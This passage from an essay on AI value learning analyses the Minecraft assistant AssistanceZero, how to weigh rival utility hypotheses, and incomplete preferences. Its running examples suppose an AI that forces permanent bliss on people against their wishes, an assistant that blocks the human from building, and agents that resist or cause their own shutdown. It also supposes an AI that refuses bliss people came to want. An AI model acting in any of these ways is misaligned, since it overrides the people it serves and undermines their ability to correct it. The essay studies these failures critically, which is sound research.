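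A longer list of hypotheses also slows learning. Suppose the agent spreads its prior equally over all of them, and each observation doubles the odds of the true one against all the others combined. With 1,000 hypotheses, the agent needs about 10 observations to reach even odds on the truth. With a million it needs about 20, and with 10^400 it needs about 1,330. The agent also has to plan for all these possibilities at once, which Laidlaw and colleagues note is considered computationally intractable in general. A real agent has to approximate, and the approximation may drop the unlikely preferences that Russell wanted to keep.

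Some preferences depend on distinctions that nobody has needed to make yet. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant trained to get users' consent, by which its designers mean explicit approval. The assistant builds an emotional rapport with users, who come to approve things they would never have approved without that rapport. "Consent" could now mean either explicit approval or approval free of the assistant's influence, and the assistant's training gives it no way to tell these apart. If people agreed to electrodes because of this rapport, the assistant would believe it had their full consent. Russell's remedy covers both meanings in principle, but a machine can assign probability only to preferences it can represent.

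Designers might hope to avoid writing a list by letting an AI pick up values from the people around it. Sotala discusses AI researcher Ben Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis, which holds that an AI taught human values consistently and thoroughly as it grows to human-level intelligence will very likely act on them. Sotala considers the possibility that an AI could instead learn human-like values in training and later extend them in ways most people would reject. One reason might be that people's values depend on their needs. A commenter on Goertzel's proposal suggested that people are slow to value animals' lives partly because they eat meat, so an AI that needs no food might quickly come to regard cows' lives as equal to human ones. An AI that needed no company might also fail to see why simulated friends are not good enough. Sotala offers these as possibilities and thinks the problem is hard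 but probably solvable.

### An assistant that infers the plan of a house

Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft assistant, AssistanceZero, that shows how well an agent can do with a hypothesis space of more than 10^400 houses. The players build in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell contains one of ten block types, counting air. Each correct placement or removal of a block scores 1, and each incorrect one scores −1, whichever player makes it.

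A neural network estimates the probability of each block type in every cell and predicts what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves and choose its own. Laidlaw and colleagues had first tried a standard reinforcement-learning method, which had to learn to guess which house the human was building and to act on that guess at the same time. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments it built only about 7 per cent of the house, compared with AssistanceZero's 27 per cent. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building.

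The assistant also needed a model of the human player. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, half of them with help from an experienced player, and compared eight models:

- Two models that chose moves to maximize reward, one of them close to the noisily rational model, completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes. Real people completed 25 per cent.
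- Three models that only imitated the recordings completed 8 to 10 per cent.
- Three models that combined imitation with planning completed 25 or 26 per cent.

AssistanceZero, the assistant trained with one of the combined models, built about 26 per cent of the house when that model played the human, and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. A rival assistant, trained to imitate the experienced player much as developers train chatbots to imitate good answers, built about 3 per cent. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the rival's at 1.7 and the expert human's at 4.0. AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections particularly impressed players. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

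That correction worked because a house with lower walls was among the goals the assistant could consider. The assistant could learn from so few actions because houses are regular enough that one block is evidence about many others. But the designers took the goals from a dataset of houses, and every goal is an arrangement of blocks. A player who wanted to build the house herself would be in the same position as the climber. The assistant would finish the house for her and receive the maximum score. If she broke the blocks it had placed, it would take this as evidence that the house had no blocks there.

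Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train chatbots in the same way. A large dataset of written task descriptions would supply the possible goals, and a second language model would judge whether the chatbot had completed the task. Words can express much more than blocks can, including "I want to do this myself". Someone would still have to decide which descriptions to put in the dataset.

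### Putting rival preferences on one scale

An agent whose list does include the truth still has to compare what is at stake under each hypothesis. Suppose it gives the hedonism hypothesis a probability of only 0.05. If the hypothesis is true, permanent bliss is worth +1,000 to a woman, and if it is false, bliss is worth −10. Forcing it on her has an expected value of:

0.05 × 1,000 − 0.95 × 10 = +40.5

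If the designers had instead set the two values at +10 and −10, the result would be:

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9

The agent has the same evidence and probabilities in both cases, but it forces bliss on her in the first and leaves her alone in the second. Asking would be better than acting in the first case only if she answered wrongly less than about 16 per cent of the time.

The agent can't learn the right scale for her values by watching her. If every value in a utility function is multiplied by 100, a rational person's choices stay the same, even between gambles. Rescaling is harmless when the agent considers only one function, but it changes the result when the agent averages over two. To set the scale, the agent would need to know how strongly she would have wanted bliss if she had been a different sort of person, and nothing she does can reveal that. Her mistakes don't help either,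 because in the noisily rational model, someone whose values are ten times as large and whose β is a tenth as large behaves in exactly the same way.

The designers therefore need some rule for putting the hypotheses on one scale. Here are four outcomes with the values they might first write down:

| Outcome | If she wants only pleasure | If she wants other things too |
|---|---|---|
| Her ordinary life | 0 | 0 |
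| More leisure | 10 | 10 |
| A cure for her headaches | 100 | 1 |
| Permanent bliss | 1,000 | −10 |

They could choose one outcome as a yardstick and assume it is worth the same to her under both hypotheses. If the yardstick is more leisure, the numbers stay as they are and the agent forces bliss on her. If it is the headache cure, they have to divide the first column by 100, which makes bliss worth +10 or −10, and the agent refrains. Both yardsticks look reasonable, but someone who wants only pleasure will care more about headaches, so using the cure as the unit shrinks the value assigned to everything else she cares about.

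Another rule scales each hypothesis to have the same distance between its best and worst outcomes, so that none can dominate just by having large numbers. The designers then divide the first column by 1,000 and the second by 20. Bliss has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.425, so the agent refrains. But this result depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the designers add lifelong torture, at −1,000 in both columns, the distances become 2,000 and 1,010. The expected value of bliss rises to about +0.016, compared with about 0.010 for more leisure, so the agent now forces bliss on her, even though nobody was considering torture as an option. The same reversal occurs if the designers instead give the two columns the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely their values vary.

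The designers could also have the agent ignore the size of the stakes and choose the action favoured by the hypotheses with the most total probability. The agent would then not force bliss on her if the hypothesis favouring it had a probability of 5 per cent, but it would at 51 per cent, however terrible that would be for her if the other hypothesis were true.

Each of these rules includes a judgement about how much one possible person's wants count against another's. The utility functions and their probabilities don't contain that judgement, so the designers have to make it on ethical grounds. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided the problem in Minecraft by making every correct block worth 1, which is sensible for houses but would misrepresent a player who cared mainly about the roof.

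A broad prior makes the comparison harder. If the agent gives some probability to every possible preference, it may give a one-in-a-million chance that bliss is worth a billion. That adds 1,000 to the expected value of forced bliss, far more than the 10 the agent expects to lose from the other possibilities. Asking would then be better than acting only if the person answered wrongly less than about 1 per cent of the time. The prior might also include the possibility that bliss is worth minus a billion, in which case the decision depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger. A limit on how much any outcome can be worth would solve this, although choosing the limit is another decision about scale.

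### People who cannot rank their options

So far, we have assumed that there is a utility function for the agent to find. Under such a function, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. But a person's preferences may be incomplete. She might find that a life of bliss is neither better nor worse than a life spent bringing up her children, and that the two aren't equally good either.

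Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational to the agent. She may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. They point out that the people whose ratings train chatbots are often in this position, since they have to choose one of two answers and can't reply that they are unable to compare them.

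The woman could lose her veto this way. Suppose an agent asks her several times to choose between bliss and her children, and she picks each about half the time. A noisily rational person would do this if the two were equally good, so the agent improves the bliss by one unit. With β at 1, it expects her to choose the improved version 73 per cent of the time. She still chooses it only half the time, because a slight improvement doesn't make the options comparable. The agent concludes that β must be near zero and her answers are no better than coin tosses. In the earlier example, where the agent gave bliss an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, it stopped asking anyone who was wrong more than a third of the time. It would therefore implant the electrodes without asking her.

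Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the agent should stop assuming that preferences are complete. It could, for instance, score each outcome on several measures and call one outcome better only if it scores higher on all of them. If her ordinary life scores 4 for pleasure and 8 for real relationships, and bliss scores 10 and 0, neither is better. An agent that acted only on clear improvements would leave her alone, but it would also leave her in bliss if someone else had already put her there. Like the veto rule that Carroll and colleagues proposed, this approach favours whatever state people are already in.

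Spizzirri thinks that allowing for incomparable options only postpones the problem. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, assuming that people have utility functions is a moral commitment that looks like a technical choice. A machine can keep a list of options that no other option beats on every value, but it eventually has to pick one. It must then weight the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human, and Spizzirri says that asking a human does not scale to every decision.

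The last point is weaker for forced bliss than for, say, moderating millions of posts, because the agent needs to ask each person only one question about one permanent change, and it can wait for the answer before acting. Spizzirri claims that Berlin's argument shows the utility-function assumption to be false, which is too strong, because philosophers still disagree about whether values lack a common measure. Even with that dispute unsettled, an agent that assumes everyone can rank bliss against their ordinary life will misread anyone who can't. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from proofs in ethics, tracing several impossibility theorems to goals that can't be reduced to one another.

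Benavoli and colleagues also drop the assumption that enough of one good can always outweigh another. To solve the shutdown problem, they use lexical priority, in which a second value matters only when options tie on the first, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether people press its shutdown button, and so will try to prevent or cause this. Benavoli and colleagues derive the same result for agents that add the value of shutdown to the value of the task. In their solution, the person's instruction determines whether she prefers shutdown, and that preference takes priority over any task.

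A designer could treat refusals of bliss in the same way. If a woman's "no" took priority over any amount of pleasure, it would not matter whether the agent valued bliss at 10, 1,000 or a billion. But Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a preference is simple to state but hard to learn from data about people's choices, so designers would probably have to write it in themselves. The protection would then come from their rule and not from the agent's uncertainty. The rule also needs careful limits. If the agent had to avoid even the slightest chance of overriding someone's wishes, it could never treat an unconscious patient. But a rule that covered only explicit refusals would not protect anyone the agent had not asked.

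### An agent that never allows bliss

Designers worried about forced bliss might give the hedonism hypothesis a probability of zero or prohibit electrodes altogether, but they would then risk building an AI that refuses bliss people have come to want on reflection. A participant in the discussion of Sotala's essay worried that this could happen if the AI wrongly concluded that people did not want bliss, or if its uncertainty became a permanent part of its utility function.

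An agent that assigned zero prior probability to people really wanting bliss would treat every request for it as a mistake, however long people had thought about it. If the agent instead started at one in a million, and each request were four times as likely from people who really wanted bliss as from people who didn't, ten independent requests would bring it to about even odds. But requests from people who had been through the same centuries of argument would not be independent, so the agent would also need to judge whether the arguments that persuaded them were good.

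In the second case, the agent calculates the average of its utility functions once and never revises it. If it assigned a probability of 0.05 to bliss being worth +10 and 0.95 to bliss being worth −10, it would score bliss at −9 whatever people came to want.

Giving priority to each person's answer would avoid both failures for people who know what they want, because the agent would leave alone those who refused and give bliss to those who asked for it. But if people are uncertain or wrong, as the participant feared, the agent has to decide which error would be worse, and that depends on the values it assigns to bliss. If bliss is worth +1,000 to people who want it and −10 to people who do not, wrongly withholding it does a hundred times as much harm per person as wrongly imposing it. With values of +10 and −10, the two errors are equally bad. Withholding bliss at least leaves people able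 to continue the argument, whereas people in permanent bliss would have little reason to reopen it. But this helps only if the agent lets them change its goal once they reach a conclusion.
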